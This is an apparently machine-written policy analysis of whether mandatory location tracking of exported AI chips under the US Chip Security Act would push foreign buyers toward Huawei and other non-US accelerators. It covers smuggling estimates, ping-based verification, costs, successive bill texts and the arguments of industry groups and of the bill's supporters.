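# Whether mandatory tracking of AI chips pushes buyers toward non-US accelerators

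## What chip tracking requires and why the United States wants to export AI hardware

Chip tracking is any recurring check on where an exported AI chip is, whether by signal, software report or physical inspection. The chips concerned are accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as the data-centre GPUs of the American company Nvidia or the Ascend series of the Chinese company Huawei. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China. Smugglers have evaded those controls on a large scale, and many in Congress now want to make tracking mandatory. This would create a legal duty to provide some way of checking that an exported chip has not ended up in China.

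The US government also wants the rest of the world to build its AI on American chips, servers, cloud services, software and models, a package that officials call the American AI stack. Mandatory tracking could conflict with this aim, because a data-centre operator in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur who dislikes it might buy from Huawei or another supplier whose chips don't have to be tracked. How likely that is depends partly on what tracking would require the operator to do.

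### How chips reach China

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a country or user that is not allowed to have it. AI chips are fairly easy to divert because the designer often does not deal with the final customer, and a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained to Emily Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described a typical scheme in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.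 He put the size of shipments at anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The most careful public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 466,000 chips over 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. In computing power, that is about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. *Diversion and resale* then scales the figure up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and combines the result with a separate estimate based on the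 number of black-market vendors in China. The total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Rates of 10% and 80% give very different totals, and the evidence does not settle which is nearer the truth. Most of the allegations are also still unproven in court.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, is responsible for catching smugglers. It has licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and occasional visits to customers abroad. But Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Reuters that once chips are overseas, BIS cannot tell which ones to investigate first. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) describes the agency's small budget and outdated technology, and doubts that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the resource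 gap.

### How a ping bounds a chip's distance

The technique that gets most attention is ping-based location verification: a trusted server times an authenticated signal to the chip and back, and the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* made the case for it in 2024, and an unsigned technical outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, fills in the engineering. Simplified a little, it goes like this:

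1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and stores it in a security module on the chip.
2. The chip's owner adjusts the data centre's firewall so that the chip can exchange messages with "landmarks", trusted servers in known places.
3. A landmark sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with the secret key, which proves that the reply came from that chip and no other. On most accelerators an ordinary processor has to carry the messages, but it cannot produce the signature.
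4. The landmark records the round-trip time. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only add delay.
5. Half the shortest round trip, multiplied by the speed of light in optical fibre, gives the greatest possible distance between chip and landmark.

Light in fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal takes T milliseconds one way, the chip can be no more than D = 200 × T kilometres away.

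IAPS gives the example of a chip sold to a Japanese company and checked from a landmark in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the maximum distance D is 200 × 4.665 = 933 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka doesn't reach China, so the chip passes. The circle does reach North Korea, but IAPS thinks it extremely unlikely that a chip there could answer Osaka in under 5 ms. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is 24.24 ms and D is 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers most of China and many other places. The check therefore can't rule out China, which gives BIS reason to ask about the chip, but it doesn't show that the chip is in Shanghai.

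Faking a chip's location is possible but difficult. A smuggler can easily add delay, for instance with a VPN, but that only widens the circle of possible locations. Removing delay is harder. A private fibre line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so it might fool a system that converts delay to distance using ordinary internet speeds, but its signals still cannot exceed 200 km per millisecond. Radio or laser links could in principle, so a cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. But then the chip that really is in Tokyo gets a circle of about 1,400 km, which includes part of China, and it fails the test. IAPS thought the stricter limit might cause more than half of legitimate chips to fail in this way. Placing landmarks closer to the data centres would help but would cost more.

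A ping gives the landmark the chip's identity and a rough distance. With enough landmarks, the typical error is under 100 km, according to the technical outline, which is accurate enough to identify the country in most places but not the building. The ping does not show what the chip is computing. Checking that would be workload verification, which reveals far more. A ping also does not require a kill switch, a feature that lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely.

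The method also works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so, as Avellar points out, it gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. It cannot reach data centres that keep their machines off the internet, and it would not detect a Chinese company renting time on a chip that is legally in Malaysia.

### Which methods work, and what they cost

CSET's Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of chip-tracking method in a review that Tavenner described in October 2026: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory-management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, network mapping and pings. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

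Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, researchers cited by IAPS built a working GPS-spoofing attack for about $200, and GPS signals are also unreliable inside a data centre. Avellar warns that the owner of a diverted chip could stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

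CSET compared the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result, though it comes from a model and not a working system. In its companion cost study, CSET recommends pings for routine checks, supplemented by a small number of inspections.

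The servers needed for tracking would add little to the cost of each chip, so if tracking puts foreign buyers off, the price of the servers is unlikely to be the reason. IAPS guessed in 2024 that a basic scheme, with a few dozen landmarks at most, would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year if a million chips are exported, and $25 to $125 if only 100,000 are. An H100 sold for about $25,000 in several of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI tabulated, so even the highest of these figures is half of one per cent of the price. The later estimate leaves out the firmware update, the investigators who would follow up failed checks, and whatever buyers would spend on configuring their networks.

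### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the Senate and House in May 2025. It covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which export-control rules list under codes such as 3A090 and 4A090. As introduced in the House, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on all such products.

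The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the bill record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A Supermicro co-founder had been indicted a week earlier, which gave the bill new urgency according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Rehman (2026) quotes the main passages of the new text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes a clause on kill switches that the May 2025 version lacked.

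| | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | Any of several mechanisms, including pings and periodic on-site audits, that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reporting duty | Licence holders report credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or shows signs of tampering | Companies report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that no diversion has occurred, after reasonable time for checks and repairs |
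| Government record of chips | Commerce may keep one, with each chip's location and end user | Commerce may keep one, with the same contents |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce studies them within one year, workload verification included, and must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce studies them within two years and may require those it finds appropriate |
| Disabling a chip | Commerce studies ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips | No duty to fit a kill switch or geofencing |

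Most of the changes make the bill less burdensome for buyers. The May text required verifying a chip's location. The March text requires verifying only that the chip has not gone somewhere forbidden, which a ping can do without revealing which building it is in. Operators whose machines are offline could accept audits instead. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits are too weak, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first, and says inspections should be random or at very short notice. That seems right, though a tougher rule on this point would also be more intrusive.

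The reporting duty, by contrast, became broader. The May version required an exporter to report problems that came to its attention, while under the March version a lack of confirmation that nothing is wrong is enough to require a report. An exporter would therefore eventually have to tell BIS about a chip that stopped responding, even if the cause was a broken network card in a legitimate data centre.

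Both sides tend to oversimplify who would hold the data. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. That is broadly true of the routine checks, but BIS would receive reports of failed checks, and both versions let the Commerce Department build a central record of every exported chip. Rehman would like that record to be compulsory.

Workload verification is probably the part of the May text most likely to alarm a foreign customer, because it concerns what the customer is doing and not just where. The bill called only for a study of its feasibility, costs and risks, but Commerce would then have had to impose any mechanism it judged appropriate. Under the March text, the department may decide whether to add requirements of this general kind, and it has more time, with two years for the study and up to two more to impose a requirement.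 If the bill became law this month, the full period would run to the end of 2030.

People disagree about whether even the basic deadline is realistic. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but a ping system may not need such changes. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a rollout could take as little as six months using security features already in Nvidia's processors, and mentions a successful demonstration on H100s with rented Google servers. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the requirements were technically doable.

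In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The defence bill nearly always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the plan on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, and the text of the defence package could appear within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

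As of 5 December 2026, mandatory tracking is close to becoming law, though the final wording may differ from the committee's. Ahead of Congress, Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

### Why Washington wants its chips abroad

The White House endorsed both policies in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. In the same chapter, on international policy, it called for exporting the full American AI stack to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. It argued that if the United States did not meet foreign demand, those countries would turn to its rivals.

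On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. The department launched the program in October 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The department chooses which packages receive government support, which can include loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

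Staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and shifting policy at BIS have hampered the US push to export AI chips, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg article that CSET summarises in *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). BIS would also have to act on the tracking reports.

It matters whose chips a foreign data centre runs partly because foreign sales help to pay for the next generation of chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia made $2.4 billion last quarter from its less advanced chips in China alone, even though it tells investors to expect nothing from that market.

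Software probably matters more in the long run. Programmers write AI code with a particular chip maker's tools, such as Nvidia's CUDA platform. A team that has spent years with CUDA has code, habits and trained staff that do not transfer easily to Huawei's equivalent, so its next order is likely to go to Nvidia too. Its bug reports and shared code also improve CUDA for other users. Likewise, every large customer that builds on Huawei's Ascend chips gives Huawei more of the users it needs to improve its software, and that customer may be hard to win back.

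Exporting AI hardware also gives the United States influence. A government that depends on American hardware has reason to care about American licensing decisions, and Washington can attach conditions to sales, such as tracking. Having the best models does not secure this influence by itself. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models become more valuable as people adopt them for specific uses, even when they are not the product of the most advanced chips.

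It is less certain that selling chips produces the dependence. In the best-known attempt, the United States decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, partly to keep Chinese developers on American designs. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find no sign that the decision has altered China's drive to build its own stack. But China has a government determined to replace foreign suppliers and a domestic industry to do it with, and most of the countries the export programme is meant for have neither.

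Supporters of tracking in Congress also want to export American AI hardware. The opening clauses of the May 2025 bill state that American technology should be the foundation of the global AI ecosystem, and suggest that better detection of smuggling could allow looser controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether global trust in American technology would survive such measures. Nvidia and the industry's trade groups have opposed the tracking requirements.

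## The case that tracking drives foreign buyers away

On commercial grounds, opponents argue that a tracking law would give foreign customers another reason to distrust American technology, when many already worry about how much control Washington has over it. Three trade groups have made this argument to Congress: the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose 80 members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia; the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia also belongs; and TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies more broadly.

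Even a buyer with no intention of reselling its chips, such as a government ministry, may object to a foreign government keeping a record of where they are. The Pentagon, for example, would be unlikely to run a data centre on chips that had to report their location under a Chinese law.

Put together, the opponents' statements describe five steps from a US law to a lasting loss of customers. Each step would need its own evidence:

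1. Congress makes tracking compulsory, and foreign buyers take this as a sign that the US government controls the chips. The best evidence would be buyers who accept tracking in a contract with Nvidia but object once a US law requires it.
2. Buyers come to fear surveillance, new security holes, or a later decision in Washington to switch the chips off. To show this, one would want statements or tender documents from buyers that mention location checks, and not just American technology in general.
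3. Huawei or another rival advertises chips as "tracking-free". Real sales pitches would show this, if they reached buyers who were otherwise leaning towards American chips.
4. Some of those buyers switch, meaning that they buy a non-US accelerator where they would otherwise have bought a US one. An order for Huawei chips would not prove this, because the buyer might have wanted a lower price or failed to get a US export licence. The rival also needs enough chips to sell.
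5. The buyer's developers write their code for the rival's software, so later orders go to the rival too. It would take several years of repeat orders to confirm this.

The fifth step in the argument is that lost orders can become a strategic problem. TechNet argues that an initial shift towards competitors can, over time, erode both US market share and American influence over AI abroad. Besides Chinese competitors, CSIS thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain, because customers may see their products as coming with fewer political conditions. A few large government projects could give a rival the users it lacks, so the argument doesn't depend on most buyers leaving.

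### Worries that ITI calls unfounded

ITI made its case in March 2026, the week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider the bill. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published by the Indian technology site DQIndia, ITI's Mike Flynn accepted that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. But he objected to the government requiring it, arguing that foreign customers would see a mandate as Washington tightening its control over American AI technology.

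Flynn wrote that allies and partners were already raising concerns, which he called unfounded, about the security, privacy and reliability of American technology. Some were looking to replace US software with open-source alternatives, some had banned certain US software from government use, and some had told US vendors not to bother applying for contracts. He expected Chinese companies to market their products as tracking-free if the bill passed. Partner countries would then have to choose between faster American technology and a Chinese option they might see as more reliable and private.

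He thought the bill's reference to workload verification would make things worse, because even a mention of reporting on what customers compute would alarm them. He proposed giving BIS more money and staff instead.

Flynn's examples are reasonable evidence that governments act on distrust of American suppliers. But they concern software, and they happened without any tracking law, so they don't show that location checks would add to that distrust. The same goes for the example in his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) says the EU was considering a proposal to assess its reliance on foreign cloud services, driven by fears of a US "kill switch". A cloud company can cut off a customer directly, but a ping to a chip gives nobody that power.

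It may seem odd that Flynn calls these worries unfounded and still expects them to change what countries buy. But buyers act on what they believe, and they cannot easily check a chip's firmware or predict what Congress will do next. A simple model makes this clearer. A buyer has reason to switch when

p × L > A

where p is the probability the buyer gives to Washington one day misusing its access, L is what the buyer would then lose, and A is how much more the American chips are worth to it than the rival's. The true probability does not appear anywhere in the formula.

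Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer would lose $1 billion if Washington disabled its data centre, and that a tracking law raises p from 1% to 3%. The expected loss rises from $10 million to $30 million. The law makes this buyer switch only if the American advantage, A, is between those two figures. If A is $200 million, the buyer still orders from Nvidia. So a false belief can reduce sales, but mainly among buyers who were already close to choosing something else. Flynn's own description of the American stack as the higher-performing one suggests that A is large for many buyers.

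TechNet warns that the "mere perception" of US visibility into a country's infrastructure could lead its regulators to restrict American hardware or require locally controlled alternatives. Companies there would then have to switch even if they trusted Nvidia completely. CSIS compares this to the American F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the jet, partly because of US control through its embedded software. Rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part, so it is hard to say how much the software mattered.

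If the worries are unfounded, the US government and the chipmakers could try to dispel them, but the industry's campaign may be making that harder. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025, they cited American experts' claims about tracking and remote disabling, according to CSIS. Rivals can likewise quote an American trade group's warning that tracking would look like government control.

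### Nvidia's post against backdoors

Nvidia published its best-known statement on the subject, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in August 2025. By then, a senior US official had confirmed discussions about "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to the chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

In the post, Nvidia argues against building a kill switch or backdoor into a GPU. It says either would help hackers by creating a single point of failure, while good security relies on several independent safeguards. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. It rejects the comparison with "find my phone" features because those are optional software that the user controls. Nvidia says it has always supported open, transparent diagnostic and monitoring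 software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

Nvidia's post does not directly discuss location checks. Its parking-brake comparison doesn't fit them, because a location ping cannot stop a chip from working, and the March 2026 version of the bill does not require a kill switch. A ping also need not be secret or hardwired. But mandatory tracking would fail one of Nvidia's tests, because the customer could not refuse it. The post therefore supports an objection about consent, which is narrower than the objection its title suggests.

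Nvidia itself has since moved away from that test. In December 2025 it presented its monitoring software as optional, and said the software was read-only and could not change how a GPU operated. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had also built a feature that could use time delays to indicate which country a chip was in. Under the requirement of 30 November 2026, neoclouds outside the United States can no longer refuse the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says that they will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Bloomberg described the wider compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter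 controls.

This weakens ITI's distinction between commercial and government tracking. A neocloud in Malaysia will have to run location software to satisfy its supplier, and the results will be available for US government audits. A law would still go further, because it would bind every chipmaker and Nvidia could not drop it if customers complained. But buyers who object to the US government seeing this information have reason to object to the new contract term too. It is too early to know whether any neocloud will switch because of the term.

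### Whether tracking makes chips easier to attack

Some opponents think tracking would create real dangers, which would make buyers' fears well founded. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and to its allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might locate or disrupt chips in military or government systems. Older chips could keep the flaw for years, and security teams already struggle to protect products that manufacturers no longer support. Hoefer (2025) similarly warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would leave a digital footprint that broadcasts sensitive locations more than it protects them.

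The center overstates the risk when it says manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch, which could endanger lives if the chips ran medical or safety equipment. This claim rests on a clause in the original Senate bill that told officials only to examine ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips. The center and Nvidia both cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, but a location ping gives the government no access to a customer's data.

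The more modest version of the objection is sound, because any code that answers outside messages can contain bugs, and the operator has to let those messages through its firewall. The CAIS Action Fund replies that chips already transmit a lot of data on temperature and power consumption, so adding location would require little technical change. That is a fair reply for an ordinary cloud provider, but an operator that deliberately keeps its machines offline would have to rely on the physical audits that the March 2026 text permits.

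The bill's sponsors have tried to address the problem. CSIS notes that the original bill required the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms did not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. A June 2026 House version provides for consulting experts in hardware security and privacy, among others, so that the mechanisms follow best practice. A foreign security agency would probably still want to test the finished mechanism before trusting that it is secure.

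### Feasibility and the industry's motives

The industry's earlier letters focused more on whether tracking would work than on whether buyers would leave. In July 2025 seven trade groups, including the SIA and TechNet, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They objected that nobody had tested the technology at global scale or against determined adversaries, that it would have to cover tens of millions of chips and servers, and that many data centres have little or no internet connection. They wanted NIST, the government's standards agency, to assess the methods before Congress required any. They listed damage to trust in American technology as one of several harms.

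By March 2026 the SIA was emphasizing trust more. Its president, John Neuffer, called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in a statement that DQIndia published as *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. He said that rushing to require them risked undermining global trust in American chips and the effort to export the American AI stack.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, responded to doubts about feasibility by calling the demand for validation at global scale a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. It also quoted Nvidia's description of software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

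Representative Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia goes further. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, so it depends on the word of Foster, who wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account easy to believe, at least for data centres with an internet connection.

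Foster's account weakens the SIA's claim that tracking may be infeasible. It weakens ITI's argument much less, because buyers could resent tracking even if it works perfectly.

The opponents also have money at stake. The US semiconductor industry made about three-quarters of its sales abroad in 2023, according to the SIA figures that Flynn cited to the Senate, and a chipmaker earns revenue on a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it to China. If Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is right and they cost around $25,000 each, the trade was worth nearly $12 billion over two years. Some of that went to middlemen, and Nvidia could no doubt have sold some of the chips elsewhere, but the industry still has a financial reason to prefer weaker enforcement.

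These companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but they could still be right. They talk to foreign customers every day and may well hear complaints that never become public. But it would help them a lot to identify a customer who had threatened to switch suppliers because of location checks, and neither ITI's article nor the statements from the SIA and TechNet name one.

The industry is also divided. In September 2026 ITI wrote to the armed services committees, asking them to strip the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills from the annual defence bill because they would hurt US dominance in global markets. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported all three bills and left ITI over the letter. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has its own interest in the bills. ITI criticised the bills together,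 so it is hard to tell how much of the predicted damage it attributes to tracking.

Perhaps unintentionally, Foster has given foreign buyers some reason to fear that tracking is only a first step. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill that would also stop chips from booting if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. In the November 2026 interview he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

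## The case that tracking helps US chips sell

Some supporters of the Chip Security Act expect a tracking law to increase American chip exports, because Washington would be willing to approve more of them. The bill's sponsors make this argument, as do the CAIS Action Fund (the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety) and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. FDD Action, a national-security advocacy group, backs the bill as a way to stop smuggling and protect the American lead in AI.

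Supporters often run together three claims:

1. Tracking lets regulators approve sales that they would otherwise refuse.
2. Location checks reveal so little that an honest buyer has no reason to leave.
3. American chips are so far ahead that buyers would stay even if they disliked tracking.

Only the claim about regulators predicts extra sales. The other two, if true, show that tracking would lose few of the existing ones.

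### Sales that regulators would otherwise refuse

*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that without tracking, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) faces an "impossible choice." It can block shipments to regions where smuggling is common, which pushes honest customers there towards Chinese technology and makes the United States look like an unreliable supplier. Or it can approve the shipments and let smugglers send many of the chips to China. With location checks, BIS could approve a sale to Malaysia and find out if the chips later left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) makes a similar argument, describing the bill as essential to spreading the American AI stack without helping adversaries.

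A simple condition shows how this would work. An official who weighs costs against benefits approves a sale when

B > d × H

where B is the benefit of the sale to the United States, d is the chance that someone diverts the chips, and H is the harm if they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is $50 million, H is $400 million and d is 20%. The expected harm is $80 million, so the official refuses. If tracking cuts d to 5%, the expected harm falls to $20 million and the official approves.

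A licence refusal matters much more to a buyer than a location check. It rules out the American chip entirely, so the buyer may turn to Huawei even if it fully trusts the US government. A buyer offered a tracked Nvidia chip can still get the better product if it decides that outweighs its worries about Washington. A modest number of new approvals could therefore make up for quite a lot of reluctance among other buyers.

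Tracking reduces diversion mainly by making smugglers expect to be caught, or by exposing them before they can place a second order. It is therefore a weaker deterrent against a shell company that plans to disappear after one large shipment. In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) described a Singapore data centre that Nvidia inspected and approved, then found empty a week or two later. Regular pings would have revealed the problem sooner but, as Foster acknowledged, would not have kept the chips in Singapore or stopped them from working in China.

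Foster, who leads the bill in the House with Huizenga, said that countries with "intermediate levels of trust" would also need chips that stop working without a current licence. The argument about approvals matters most for these countries, since Washington has less reason to refuse its closest allies. If one of the bill's sponsors thinks location checks are not enough there, officials may agree.

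### What the government would have to do in return

Tracking opens new markets only if officials approve more sales once it is in place, and the bill doesn't oblige them to. The original text listed greater flexibility in export controls among the hoped-for benefits. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered for the House defence bill in June, drops that finding. Under it, the Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days, with "any recommendations" for allowing chips with security mechanisms into more countries. Commerce could recommend nothing, and a recommendation would not itself change the controls.

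The amendment lets Commerce vary the required mechanisms by region and by company. A trusted buyer might face only light checks, which would make tracking easier to accept but would not guarantee that Commerce approves the sale.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the only official estimate of the bill's effect on licences, projects that the committee's version would increase the number of export licences denied. It is a budget estimate and does not consider what would happen if Commerce later relaxed its policy. The office also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties. Still, the estimate points to a real problem with the supporters' argument. Applicants for these licences have no presumption of approval, so the bill would add a condition to a permission that BIS can already refuse.

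The Congressional Budget Office also expects BIS to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Their work would include processing licence applications. If Congress passes the law without providing the money, approvals could slow.

Congress is not inclined to loosen controls either. According to Faisal, negotiators have combined the tracking bill with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. These measures target China, so Congress could pass them and still welcome larger sales to Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. But data-centre operators in those countries would see Congress add new restrictions along with the tracking requirement,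 without any guaranteed benefit.

Six companies argued in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders that mandatory tracking would increase US chip sales. They predicted faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The companies, which include GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, sell technology for tracking sensitive shipments and would probably gain business from the mandate. GeoComply's chief executive, Kip Levin, said verification would give legitimate buyers a way to prove compliance and policymakers the confidence to approve broader exports.

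That could well happen, but the letter is a prediction by companies with something to sell, much like the trade groups' warnings on the other side. A commitment from BIS to approve particular kinds of sale, or a data-centre operator's statement that it would order more chips, would be much better evidence.

GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, had already offered a precedent in a February 2026 paper, *The Chip Security Act*. US sanctions rules require online financial companies to know where their users are, and the Treasury recommends using geolocation data to do this. The paper argues that the same approach could work for chips. The comparison suggests that location checks can become routine in an international industry. But to show that the checks matter, the paper cites the billions of dollars that US authorities have fined financial institutions for serving people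 in sanctioned places. It gives no example of regulators relaxing sanctions because companies had good location data.

### What a location check tells Washington

The CAIS Action Fund says that tracking reveals little private information. A ping gives a chip's location to within about 50 miles and doesn't show what the chip is computing. Data-centre operators already record each GPU's temperature and power consumption, and changes in power use could reveal when a company is training a model. The group argues that a customer who lets a supplier collect that information has little reason to object to sharing a rough location.

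This defence is stronger where an export needs a licence, because the application already states where the chips are supposed to go. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the reporting duty as a requirement to tell Commerce when a chip turns up somewhere else. For an honest buyer with a licence, a ping therefore mostly confirms, less precisely, what the US government already knows.

The comparison with temperature readings is less convincing because it ignores who receives the data. An operator can keep its temperature readings to itself or share them with a supplier it has chosen, while some location results would go to BIS. Huizenga's amendment would also let Commerce verify a chip's ownership and location by any means it considers appropriate. Commerce could demand information for its central record from anyone involved in selling, distributing or physically guarding the chips.

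The amendment also doesn't limit the accuracy of a check to 50 miles. That figure depends on how far the landmarks are from the chips, and Foster has proposed putting a trusted device inside the data centre. The device, which could be a locked-down iPhone connected to the building's network, would send a challenge to each GPU in turn and wait for the GPU to sign and return it. Light travels at most 3 km in 10 microseconds, so if a reply comes back within that time, the chip must be within 1.5 km of the device, or just under a mile. A check like that could confirm the site as well as the country. A defence ministry might object to this, but many commercial operators wouldn't, since their addresses are public.

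Buyers may also worry more about later requirements than about the first one. Foster wants operating licences, which owners might have to renew every six months, and he sees renewal as a chance to enforce reporting on what large groups of chips are doing. Such reporting is much closer to workload verification than to a ping.

Foster addresses the fear that Washington alone would control the licences. In his example, six countries would each hold part of the cryptographic key, and any four could issue a licence together. This arrangement might reassure an ally, but the Chip Security Act does not include it, and a future licensing law might not either.

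The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring one. The Huizenga amendment similarly states that it does not direct the commerce secretary to require a kill switch and does not limit the department's other enforcement powers. If Commerce later develops requirements for enhanced mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks.

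Congress could address part of this problem by prohibiting Commerce from requiring a kill switch. Pings and audits would find smuggled chips just as well without one. But the prohibition would rule out Foster's next step, and a later Congress could repeal it.

### How long buyers would put up with it

Buyers who dislike tracking may still have no good alternative to US chips. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China and cosponsors the bill, as saying that China itself recognises the superiority of American AI innovation.

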